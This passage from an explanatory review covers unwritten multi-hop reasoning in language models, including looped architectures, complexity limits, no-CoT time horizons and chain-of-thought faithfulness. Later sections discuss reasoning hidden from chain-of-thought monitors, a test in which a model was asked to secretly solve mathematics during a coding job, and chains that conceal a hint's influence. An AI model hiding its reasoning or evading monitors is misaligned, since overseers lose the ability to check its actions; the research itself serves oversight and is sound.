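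Their clearest positive result came from questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama was asked who created that person's favourite language. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. No training document could have linked the fictional person to the answer, so the model must sometimes have combined the two facts. But it did so in only about a third of the cases in which it could probably recall both.

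Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent a name differently when it retrieves the name as an answer than when it uses the name to look something up. That could also explain the mixed result, since the model could have learned a form that serves both purposes during pretraining for a well-known name such as Scala, but not for Hay. Nobody has tested this, though it would fit earlier work by Biran and others, cited by Balesni and colleagues, in which models found the intermediate answer but later layers often failed to use it.

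### Steps across the layers

Small models trained on a single kind of problem give a clearer view of hidden steps, because researchers control all the training data. Pan and colleagues describe one that learned to find paths through a tree. It worked backward from the goal, and its attention heads climbed one level of the tree per layer, so the number of layers limits the number of steps. Balesni and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ye and others (2024), that transformers could learn to solve some mathematical problems only if they had enough layers.

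General-purpose models show some of the same order. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B)", asking for the value of C. The problems covered 11 rules of logic, with one or two steps each. The researchers removed information from one part of the prompt at a time and found that the facts mattered mainly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. The order was the same when the expression came before the facts, so the layout of the prompt did not cause it.

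The order alone does not show that the models apply the rules of logic, because a model using a shortcut would also have to take in the facts before answering. The study is also limited to problems that a model got right in two versions, with one fact changed between them to reverse the answer. A model that always answered "True" would fail one version, but a model that guessed at random would pass both a quarter of the time. Mistral 7B passed 35.1% of the pairs when the facts came first, so a large share of its passes may be lucky guesses. Qwen3-8B passed 75.4%, so its results are more reliable.

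In the other 2026 study, the same training produced a general method in one design and a shortcut in another. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, trained two small transformers from scratch on chains of statements in shuffled order. For instance, if a is up, b is the reverse of a, c is the same as b, and d is the reverse of c, then d is up. BERT has different parameters in each layer, and ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer. Both learned chains of four perfectly. On the fifth and sixth statements of longer chains, BERT was no better than chance, while ALBERT did much better and improved further as it learned new versions of the task.

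BERT could learn chains of four with only two layers. It could have used a shortcut, but a sound method could also finish in two rounds by combining the statements in pairs, like the parallel method for finding carries. But the full 12-layer BERT model had enough layers for many more rounds and still failed at the fifth statement. ALBERT needed at least four layers for chains of four and six for nearly perfect results on the fifth statement, which is consistent with repeating one operation along the chain.

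At first, neither BERT nor ALBERT could combine statements from versions of the task that it had learned separately. Training that gradually mixed the versions solved this for ALBERT but not for BERT, whose early shortcut had become entrenched. Both models also forgot each earlier version almost completely when they learned a new one, so ALBERT's general method did not protect it from forgetting.

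### A property of the model or of the question?

ALBERT shows that design and training can make a general method more likely, but a language model can use more than one kind of method. GPT-4o combines facts when a country links them, but mostly fails when a year does. Haiku has two routes from Dallas to Austin, one through Texas and one direct, and both are active in the same forward pass. Its rule for 6 plus 9 is memorised, but the model also uses it as a step in calculations that it cannot have memorised individually.

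"Reasoning" and "shortcut" therefore best describe the route that produces an answer. They can describe a model's performance on a task if the same route dominates on nearly all of the task's questions. For a whole model, they can only describe an average, which depends on the tester's choice of questions. GPT-4o combined the facts correctly on 7.6% of Yang and colleagues' questions overall, mainly because about 96% of the questions had a year as the intermediate answer. With equal numbers of country and year questions, it would have scored about 45%.

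## What do extra passes make computable?

A single forward pass can contain real intermediate steps, such as identifying Texas when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. But an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. Loops and written reasoning allow more steps by using the layers repeatedly, and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which problems this makes solvable in principle.

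### Steps that have to wait

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which 16 numbered nodes form a ring. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order and asks which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. If 3 points to 11, 11 to 6, 6 to 2 and 2 to 9, then four hops from 3 lead to 9. Anyone following this chain has to find out that 3 points to 11 before looking up where 11 points.

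Serial depth is the length of the longest series of computations in which each needs the result of the one before. Going hop by hop has a serial depth of four here, but parallel lookups can cover the same route in two rounds. In the first round, every node finds its successor's successor, which links 3 to 6 and 6 to 9. In the second, every node makes two of these double jumps, which links 3 to 9. Three rounds cover eight hops, and ten cover 1,024. This method does more work in total because it processes every node, not just those on the route. The number of steps a person would take is therefore a poor guide to the depth a problem requires.

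### The limit on one pass

A forward pass has the same number of layers for ten tokens as for ten thousand, so it can only handle a longer input by doing more work in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this observation in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its internal numbers have at most on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens, then a family of simple circuits can reproduce its output. The circuits consist of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least (or at most) k of its inputs are 1. The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and the longest path from input to output doesn't grow at all. A single program that needs very little memory can write out the circuit for any n. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class uniform TC⁰.

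These circuits can count, so they can tell whether a text contains an odd or even number of 1s. But they probably can't solve systems of linear equations or tell whether a path connects two points in a network, if the inputs can be of any size. Both limits depend on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than certain other complexity classes.

The assumption about precision is a minor weakness. Practical models usually use 32 bits or fewer per number, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than anyone could use. Input length matters more. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a real model solving a problem perfectly for every input that fits into it. The theorem also stops applying once the model reads its own output.

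A few extra passes don't remove the limit. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the limit applies to any procedure that runs the model a constant number of times, because a fixed number of shallow circuits in a row is still a shallow circuit. The number of passes has to grow with the size of the problem to get beyond the limit.

### Three ways to keep track of five cups

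One task is to work out the final order of five cups after a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges them. Researchers usually allow only the 60 rearrangements that amount to an even number of swaps, a set called A₅. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as theorists expect, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for lists of every length.

A model that writes can record the combined rearrangement so far after each instruction. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next instruction, so a table of 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations is enough for each pass. The model has to write one token per instruction.

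A model that doesn't write out intermediate steps can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, as the parallel method for addition combines columns. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that an ordinary transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can handle n instructions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A looped transformer can do the same by running a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then nine more layers once.

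| Method | 1,024 instructions | 1,048,576 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through an ordinary model | 45 layers | 85 layers |
| One pass through a looped model | 10 loops (89 layer applications) | 20 loops (169 layer applications) |
| Written running result | 1,024 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |

By the same formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 instructions and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, without the rounding.) The limit on a single pass therefore doesn't stop a large model from handling most lists people would give it, provided it learns this method in training.

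To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences from A₅ and recorded the longest list that the best model of each size could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula, and 24 layers were enough for roughly 300 instructions. By contrast, doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven instructions. If both trends continued, a list of 1,024 instructions would need either 32 layers or six layers with hidden states of about 2¹⁴⁸ numbers.

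How much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate tokens depends on how their number grows with the input length, n. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that if the number grows only with log n, the model stays inside TC⁰. If it grows in proportion to n, a transformer can carry out any procedure that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the one for the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a power of n. The last two results assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network.

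A transformer can therefore do more with a number of loops that grows with log n than with a number of written tokens that grows at the same rate. But if another widely held conjecture is true, the hardest problems in P have no fast parallel method, so log n loops can't solve them, while a long enough written chain can.

He and colleagues tested the written method on small transformers with lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models that wrote out the running result were right at every length. When the researchers erased the chain before the answer, accuracy on A₅ fell to chance (1 in 60). Models trained without a chain did well only on short lists, though extra layers extended the length they could handle. Their theorem also covers filler tokens, since a row of dots holds no intermediate result.

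### Shortcuts that are exact

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" for methods like pairing up the instructions. An automaton has a finite number of states, and its current state and next input determine its new state. The five cups are one example, and the carry in addition, which has only two states, is another. The paper defines a shortcut as a network that reproduces an automaton's state after each of T inputs, with a depth that grows more slowly than T.

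"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on T inputs with a shortcut whose depth is proportional to log T. Many automata have a shortcut of constant depth. For example, a single layer can find whether the number of 1s is odd or even by counting them all at once, instead of updating the answer after each input. For an automaton that tracks products in A₅, the group of even permutations of five items, a constant-depth shortcut is impossible if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

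The parallel method for carries is always correct, so it is a shortcut only in the sense of Liu and colleagues. The addition rule that looks only three columns to the right fails on some sums, which makes it a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues.

In practice, the two senses can overlap. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs, and for every automaton the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. But on the odd-or-even task, accuracy fell when the sequences were longer or the proportion of 1s changed. The models had probably learned to count the 1s and then label each total, but had seen too few examples of unusual totals to label them correctly. A partly learned exact method can thus fail in the same way as a bad rule of thumb. Transformers trained to write down each state in turn, with attention that favoured recent tokens, kept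 perfect accuracy in these tests.

### Facts stored in the parameters

Parallel methods are harder to use when the links are facts in the model's memory rather than text in the prompt. With 20 kinds of relation, a model would need a stored answer for each of 400 combinations to follow two links at once.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations. The models had to answer questions without writing out any steps, including two-hop questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test questions combined the facts in ways that had not appeared in training. The models learned two-hop questions almost perfectly from 20,000 training questions, but needed 200,000 for three hops and 2 million for four. When trained on half as many four-hop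 questions, they got only 6% right.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. They base this on only three data points, though a smaller set of facts gave a similar pattern (5 times as much data for three hops and 20 times for four). The number of possible questions grows even faster, by a factor of 20 per hop. The training data therefore covered half of the possible two-hop questions but only an eighth of the four-hop ones, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. Teaching easier questions first cut the four-hop questions the models needed from 2 million to 100,000. A lack of practice may also explain part of the failure that Balesni and colleagues found, since their models practised on far fewer combinations.

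The number of layers mattered too. On the smaller set of facts, three layers were enough to reach at least 95% accuracy on two hops, four on three hops and five on four hops. Activation patching showed that the models found the intermediate people in order, from lower to higher layers.

Yao and colleagues also prove that the required number of layers grows in proportion to the number of hops, but their theorem is much weaker than their experiments. It shows that some sets of relations require at least k/(8pdH) layers, where k is the number of hops, p the bits per number, d the width and H the number of attention heads. For their model at 16 bits, this bound requires a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops. The proof also assumes that attention doesn't depend on the person the question starts from.

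### What goes round in a loop

Dehghani and colleagues introduced an early looped model, the Universal Transformer, in 2018. It applied one layer repeatedly and could stop earlier at some positions than at others. Later designs usually repeat a block of several layers.

The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), has two input layers P, a repeated block R of four layers, and two output layers C. For a text x and r loops, it computes

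e = P(x),
s₀ = random numbers,
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r,
p = C(sᵣ),

where p is the set of probabilities for the next token. The block receives the processed input e again in every loop, along with the state from the previous loop. Without it, the result would depend too heavily on the random starting state. In training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32. At 32 loops, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although it has parameters for only eight.

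*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) showed that such loops can in theory simulate a chain of thought and can also produce several "latent thoughts" in parallel. Loops can also pass on far more information than written steps. In the model of Geiping and colleagues, a hidden state can hold about 5,000 times as much information as a token, which holds 16 bits, and the loop passes on one such state for every position in the text.

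For many tasks, this extra capacity makes no difference. The order of the five cups takes less than 6 bits to record, so one token can hold it, and writing helps because it adds steps that depend on earlier ones. A larger state should matter more when a model has to keep several possibilities open. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) also points out that each written step lengthens the text, while looping does not.

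Sesodia and colleagues examined what the loops compute on the ring of nodes. In most successful runs, a model with enough loops advanced about one hop per loop. A model with only four loops for eight hops made several hops per loop. Nodes the model had already passed gradually faded from the hidden state. When the researchers copied in the state from a walk that had started at a different node, the model finished that walk instead. In two of three runs, this worked every time once two loops had passed. The models had therefore learned a step-by-step procedure and used its intermediate results, even though training had rewarded only their final text.

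### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news outlet The Information reported that the model used looping. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article described a design similar to that of Geiping and colleagues and reported that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning legible.

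OpenAI has confirmed much less. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the computation depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A model with no loops and up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit that description. The post's author guesses from Pachocki's statement that Astra uses three or four loops. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's depth when it released that model, so the absolute depth can't be worked out from his statement.

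How much doubling the depth helps depends on the model's method. If the model advances one hop per layer, doubling the depth doubles the number of hops. If it combines steps in pairs, going from 45 layers to 85 raises the limit from about a thousand steps to a million. In the post, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says experts in circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to restrict a system much.

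Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, notes that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose number of loops OpenAI could easily increase later. Published evidence is mixed on whether this would be useful. Geiping and colleagues' model can run 64 loops, but according to an AI-written literature summary in the post, the largest looped model so far, with 20 billion parameters, uses two.

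### What training finds

Theorems about what a network can compute concern the best possible parameters, which training may never reach. The ring puzzle shows how far short training can fall. Sesodia and colleagues compared a block of four layers run eight times with an ordinary 32-layer model. Both apply 32 layers, but the ordinary model has eight times as many parameters. Separate layers could do almost as well as shared layers on any task, so the ordinary model should have been at least as capable.

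The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the parameters. At the standard rate, the looped model solved the puzzle in all five runs and the ordinary model in none. When the researchers lowered the rate to about a third of that, the ordinary model succeeded in four runs out of five. At a tenth of the standard rate, each model succeeded only once. The ordinary model therefore had enough depth, and looping made a solution easier to find. On a ring of 32 nodes, neither model did well. Of the three looped runs, the best managed six hops, another managed one, and the third managed none. The ordinary model never got past one.

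The successful ordinary models also seemed to work differently. For a four-hop question, the researchers could not read any later node from the hidden state at the answer position until layer 26, and then they could read all four within five layers. The earlier layers may still have computed something useful at other positions, such as longer jumps between nodes, which these probes would have missed.

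Written reasoning has a similar gap between what is possible and what models learn. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer can learn a chain of thought from short examples and carry it out correctly on longer ones only if the problem is in TC⁰. The proof assumes an idealised account of training, a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding position. For a harder problem, a model may learn every chain up to the length it has seen and still fail at some greater length, though the theorem doesn't specify how much greater.

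A model that simulates a computer has to find the latest value of a memory cell in a long and growing record of changes, which is difficult. Kraus and colleagues give each cell its own "signpost" token and record each change of value, so that the model can work out the current value by counting changes. If the supply of signposts can grow with the problem, the same theory guarantees that a transformer can learn to simulate any computer program. In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch on permutations and two other tasks did not generalise to longer problems when they used ordinary chains, but did better when they used signposts and recorded changes.

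## How much can models work out without writing?

The clearest experiments on unwritten reasoning steps used small models trained on artificial facts. GPT-4o, a commercial model, combined two real facts only 5.7% of the time when the link between them was a year. Much newer models did considerably better in results published in January 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who commented on Astra's depth.

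### Chains of stored facts

Greenblatt's questions link facts a model has already learned, and the model has to answer immediately. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. A three-hop question might ask for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is a poet's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

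To limit guessing, Greenblatt used question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He applied the same rule to the intermediate answers. He combined unrelated facts so that models were unlikely to have memorised the combinations, but he did not search training text for them as Yang and colleagues did. He also avoided descriptions that work like names. A model can read "17th US president" as another way of writing "Andrew Johnson", so a question about that president's birthday needs only one lookup. Missing knowledge was not the obstacle, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning.

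If Gemini had a constant 60% chance of making each link, it would get 36% of three-hop questions right, which is close to the actual 34%. It would get 22% of four-hop questions right, but it actually got almost none beyond chance. Perhaps the model runs out of layers. The four-hop questions also tend to need an obscure number partway through, such as the day of the month an Oscar winner was born, so harder facts may explain some of the drop.

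Greenblatt measured Gemini's scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after each question. Without this help, Gemini got 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did not help the models of the time, so newer models have evidently learned to use such filler. The numbers give the model 300 more positions at which to process the question before answering, but no more layers.

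Models seem to struggle mainly with retrieving facts in sequence. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Models were also better at adding up several unrelated facts, which they can look up at the same time, than at following the same number of hops. When Gemini had to recall and add six numbers, it came within 10 of the correct total about three-quarters of the time, although half of the totals were above 288.

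Hidden reasoning may have inflated the Gemini scores, because Google does not let users switch off that model's reasoning. To guard against this, Greenblatt supplied the beginning of each reply, counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, and capped replies at 20 tokens. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

### Three minutes of human work

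The number of hops is a narrow measure, since few real tasks are chains of trivia questions. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) extended Greenblatt's work to 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and used prompts and limits on the output format to stop the models from reasoning in writing.

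The researchers measured each question's difficulty by how long a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of human times. As a second measure, they ran OpenAI's o3-mini on each question eight times and took the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt.

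For each model, they then fitted a curve to its success rate. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, b controls how quickly success declines, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of three minutes is therefore not a cut-off. If b were 0.5, the model would still solve a third of the tasks that take people 12 minutes, and it would fail a third of those that take 45 seconds. Nor does it mean that the model "thinks" for three minutes, as its answer may take a fraction of a second.

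GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, or 1,500 o3-mini tokens. According to Ward and colleagues, the horizon has doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had earlier found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from reasoning in writing.

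The estimate for any one model is much less certain than the trend. GPT-5.5's 95% interval runs from under a minute to about an hour. Among the short-answer tasks behind the main result, nearly all those that take people more than half an hour came from a single benchmark on detecting sabotage. As a result, Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks of under a minute and tasks of about an hour, but badly on five-minute ones. Leaving out any one benchmark made little difference to the doubling time. Using only measured human times hardly changed the doubling time's central estimate, but raised the upper end of its interval to more than five years.

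Memorised facts make the horizon harder to interpret because it scores every correct answer by the time a person would need, however the model found the answer. If a person needs ten minutes to derive a result that the model remembers, the model gets credit for a ten-minute task. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall, though they think the many reasoning questions keep the overall figure meaningful. Human minutes also don't measure serial depth, since a model may retrieve several facts at once that a person would look up one by one.

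### Astra's half hour

After GPT-6 Astra's release, people began to quote a horizon of about 30 minutes for it. The figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute measured 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An increase of that size would take a little over three years at one doubling every 373 days, and about 17 months even at the fastest rate in Ward and colleagues' interval.

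But the institute used only competition mathematics, and it warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. A follow-up to the study by Ward and colleagues, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), used a wider range of tasks, but Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where its success rate falls to half. On the short-answer benchmarks, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit.

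The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. Their final estimate was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This range agrees with the institute's figure, but it depends heavily on failures that nobody observed. Astra might well solve some real tasks that take people two or three hours.

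The scores themselves are better evidence that something changed. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles. It rose less on sudoku, from 25% to 31%, and on crosswords, from 14% to 24%. A single horizon does not show these differences between tasks.

### From the Danube to a chemical element

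Rohan Subramani at first suspected that Astra had trained on the test problems. In September 2026 he wrote 24 prompts, many with new multi-hop questions, and gave each one to Astra and Sol at least 20 times, for 540 samples per model. He told the models to give the final answer as their first token, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any sample.

One question starts from the Danube and ends with a chemical element. The model has to do the following:

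1. Work out which national capital on the river is farthest downstream.
2. Recall which inventor that city's international airport honours.
3. Count the letters in the inventor's surname.
4. Find the element with that atomic number.

Astra answered correctly 70% of the time, and Sol never did. Subramani also asked shorter and longer versions of the question, all with the same answer.

| Starting point of the question | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
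|---|---|---|---|
| The capital itself | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| A city on the Danube | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace, which is that city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Because every version has the same answer, a lucky guess or a habit of naming one particular element would have helped equally with all of them. Instead, Astra's accuracy was lowest when the question started farthest from the answer, as one would expect if Astra needed the intermediate results. (The difference between 70% and 62% is small enough to be chance.) Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, while Sol can handle two or three.

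These tests are much less systematic than the benchmarks. Asking one question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but not how many similar questions it could answer. Subramani accepts that Astra may skip a step in some of the questions, and outsiders cannot check by altering its hidden states, as Anthropic's researchers did with Haiku and the capital of Texas. Given one coded message with its solution, Astra never decoded a second message. Subramani also thinks a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra gets wrong, well short of its supposed half hour.

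### Why did Astra improve so much?

Contamination could have raised the 30.9-minute figure, but it is a poor explanation for success on questions that Subramani had just made up. Astra could have memorised some links between neighbouring facts, such as the capital and the inventor, but it is very unlikely to have memorised the whole route from Einstein's birthplace to an element.

The reported looping is a more plausible cause. Subramani suggests that a loop gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. If the fact about the airport is stored in a layer that the model has already passed when it identifies the capital, a looped model reaches that layer again in the next round. A few loops could therefore add more hops than the extra depth alone would suggest. That could explain such a large gain even if, as Pachocki says, Astra's depth is within a factor of two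 of GPT-4's. Nobody has shown that Astra retrieves facts this way.

The third candidate is better pretraining. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's own models in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* and found that unwritten reasoning improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. A base model has had only pretraining, and perplexity measures how well it predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training such predictors, and that companies should compare their models by perplexity.

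A forum post from December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without writing, and adds that changes in architecture can increase this ability further. This fits with the ability's growth since GPT-2, which began years before anyone reported loops in an OpenAI model.

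However, the pretraining result does not rule out loops. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Loops might work partly by lowering perplexity, in which case the two explanations would overlap. Perplexity only measures how well a model predicts text, so a lower score does not identify the mechanism inside Astra that lets it retrieve more facts in sequence.

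In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. It found that this control rose together with Astra's ability to work things out without writing. It did not rule out architecture as a cause of the jump in that ability, though the card is sometimes read as doing so. On present evidence, better pretraining probably explains part of the jump, and loops may well explain some of the rest. Comparing a looped and an ordinary model with the same perplexity would help separate the two effects.

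### Reasoning that leaves no text

A correct answer with no written steps doesn't show whether a model reasoned or took a shortcut. The best explanation of Astra's results on the Danube questions is that it went through most of the intermediate facts, although it wrote only the name of an element. But a remembered answer would look the same, so telling reasoning from recall requires an experiment, such as changing the number of hops while keeping the answer fixed.

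Short chains of thought need similar caution. OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter chains than Sol and leaves them empty more often. Raschka thinks the simplest explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody concluded from this that Sol was harder to interpret. Making fewer mistakes may explain why Astra backtracks less, but it doesn't explain how Astra answers a chain of four questions without writing out any reasoning.

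Unwritten reasoning also matters to people who monitor models for dangerous behaviour by reading their chains of thought. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of human reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but they doubt it is enough for complex long-term plans. Astra's horizon is probably several times longer, but it still needs to write for harder work. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming job, using problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that was looking for unrelated mathematics, and could read everything Astra wrote and did, detected the mathematics every time.

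## Does the written chain of thought produce the answer?

GPT-6 Astra can answer some multi-hop questions without writing anything down, but reasoning models still write before they answer harder ones. The text they write may not fully explain how they reach their answers. A model might have given the same answer without the text. It might need the text only for the extra computation it allows, in which case other words, or even dots, would work as well. Or it might use what the text states but also be influenced by something the text leaves out.

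Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. Most tests address only one aspect of faithfulness, so a chain can pass one and fail another. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint had a clear effect, and for each picked a chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the chain's opening sentences after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the chain 100 times.

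When more of the chain was copied into a prompt without the professor's opinion, the model gave the hinted answer more often, so it was clearly using the text. But the chain didn't mention the professor's opinion, so it would have misled anyone reading it to find out why the model had chosen B. The bias usually built up gradually over many sentences. The word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

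### Removing the text

A simple way to test whether a model needs its chain of thought is to cut the chain short and ask for an answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

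The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's written working. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model continued from the wrong figure, calculated 6% and chose a wrong option. In this case, the content of the text affected the answer.

A chain can also affect answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, but cutting the chain short changed more answers than it did on any other set except AQuA. Lanham and colleagues also found that on most tasks, larger models relied less on their chains, probably because they could answer more questions without them. Their model wrote about four sentences per question, so the percentages do not apply to current reasoning models, which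 may write thousands of words.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored the individual steps of much longer chains, in a study they later extended to newer models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the model straight after it and asked for the final result. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is

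½(|p₁₁ − p₁₀| + |p₀₁ − p₀₀|),

where p is the probability of the model's original answer. The first subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and the second gives the same information about the step under test. If the intact step raises the probability from 60% to 90% in one setting and from 10% to 20% in the other, it scores 0.2.

The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Another model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its chains and asked it to answer again.

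These figures probably overstate how much of the writing is useless. Early in a chain, a model is often still far from the answer, so its probability of giving that answer is low whether or not the latest step is correct. An early step can therefore score close to zero even if everything later depends on it. Deleting steps afterwards does not solve this problem, because once a plan has led to a calculation and the result is in the text, the plan can be removed without changing the answer.

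Retraining gives better evidence that some of the writing is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on shortened chains, and its average length on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488 with no loss of accuracy. (They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one-third.)

### A puzzling result for Kimi

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, this changed the answer less than 9% of the time for GPT-5.4 and less than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's o4-mini was the main exception, changing its answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the problems with written steps and 2% without, but deleting a single step changed its answer about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty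 concluded that Kimi depends on the structure of a chain but not on any particular step, which they call "scaffolding".

Repetition is a simpler explanation for the low figure. If a chain states a result twice, deleting only one of the statements doesn't change the answer, although the model may well need at least one of them.

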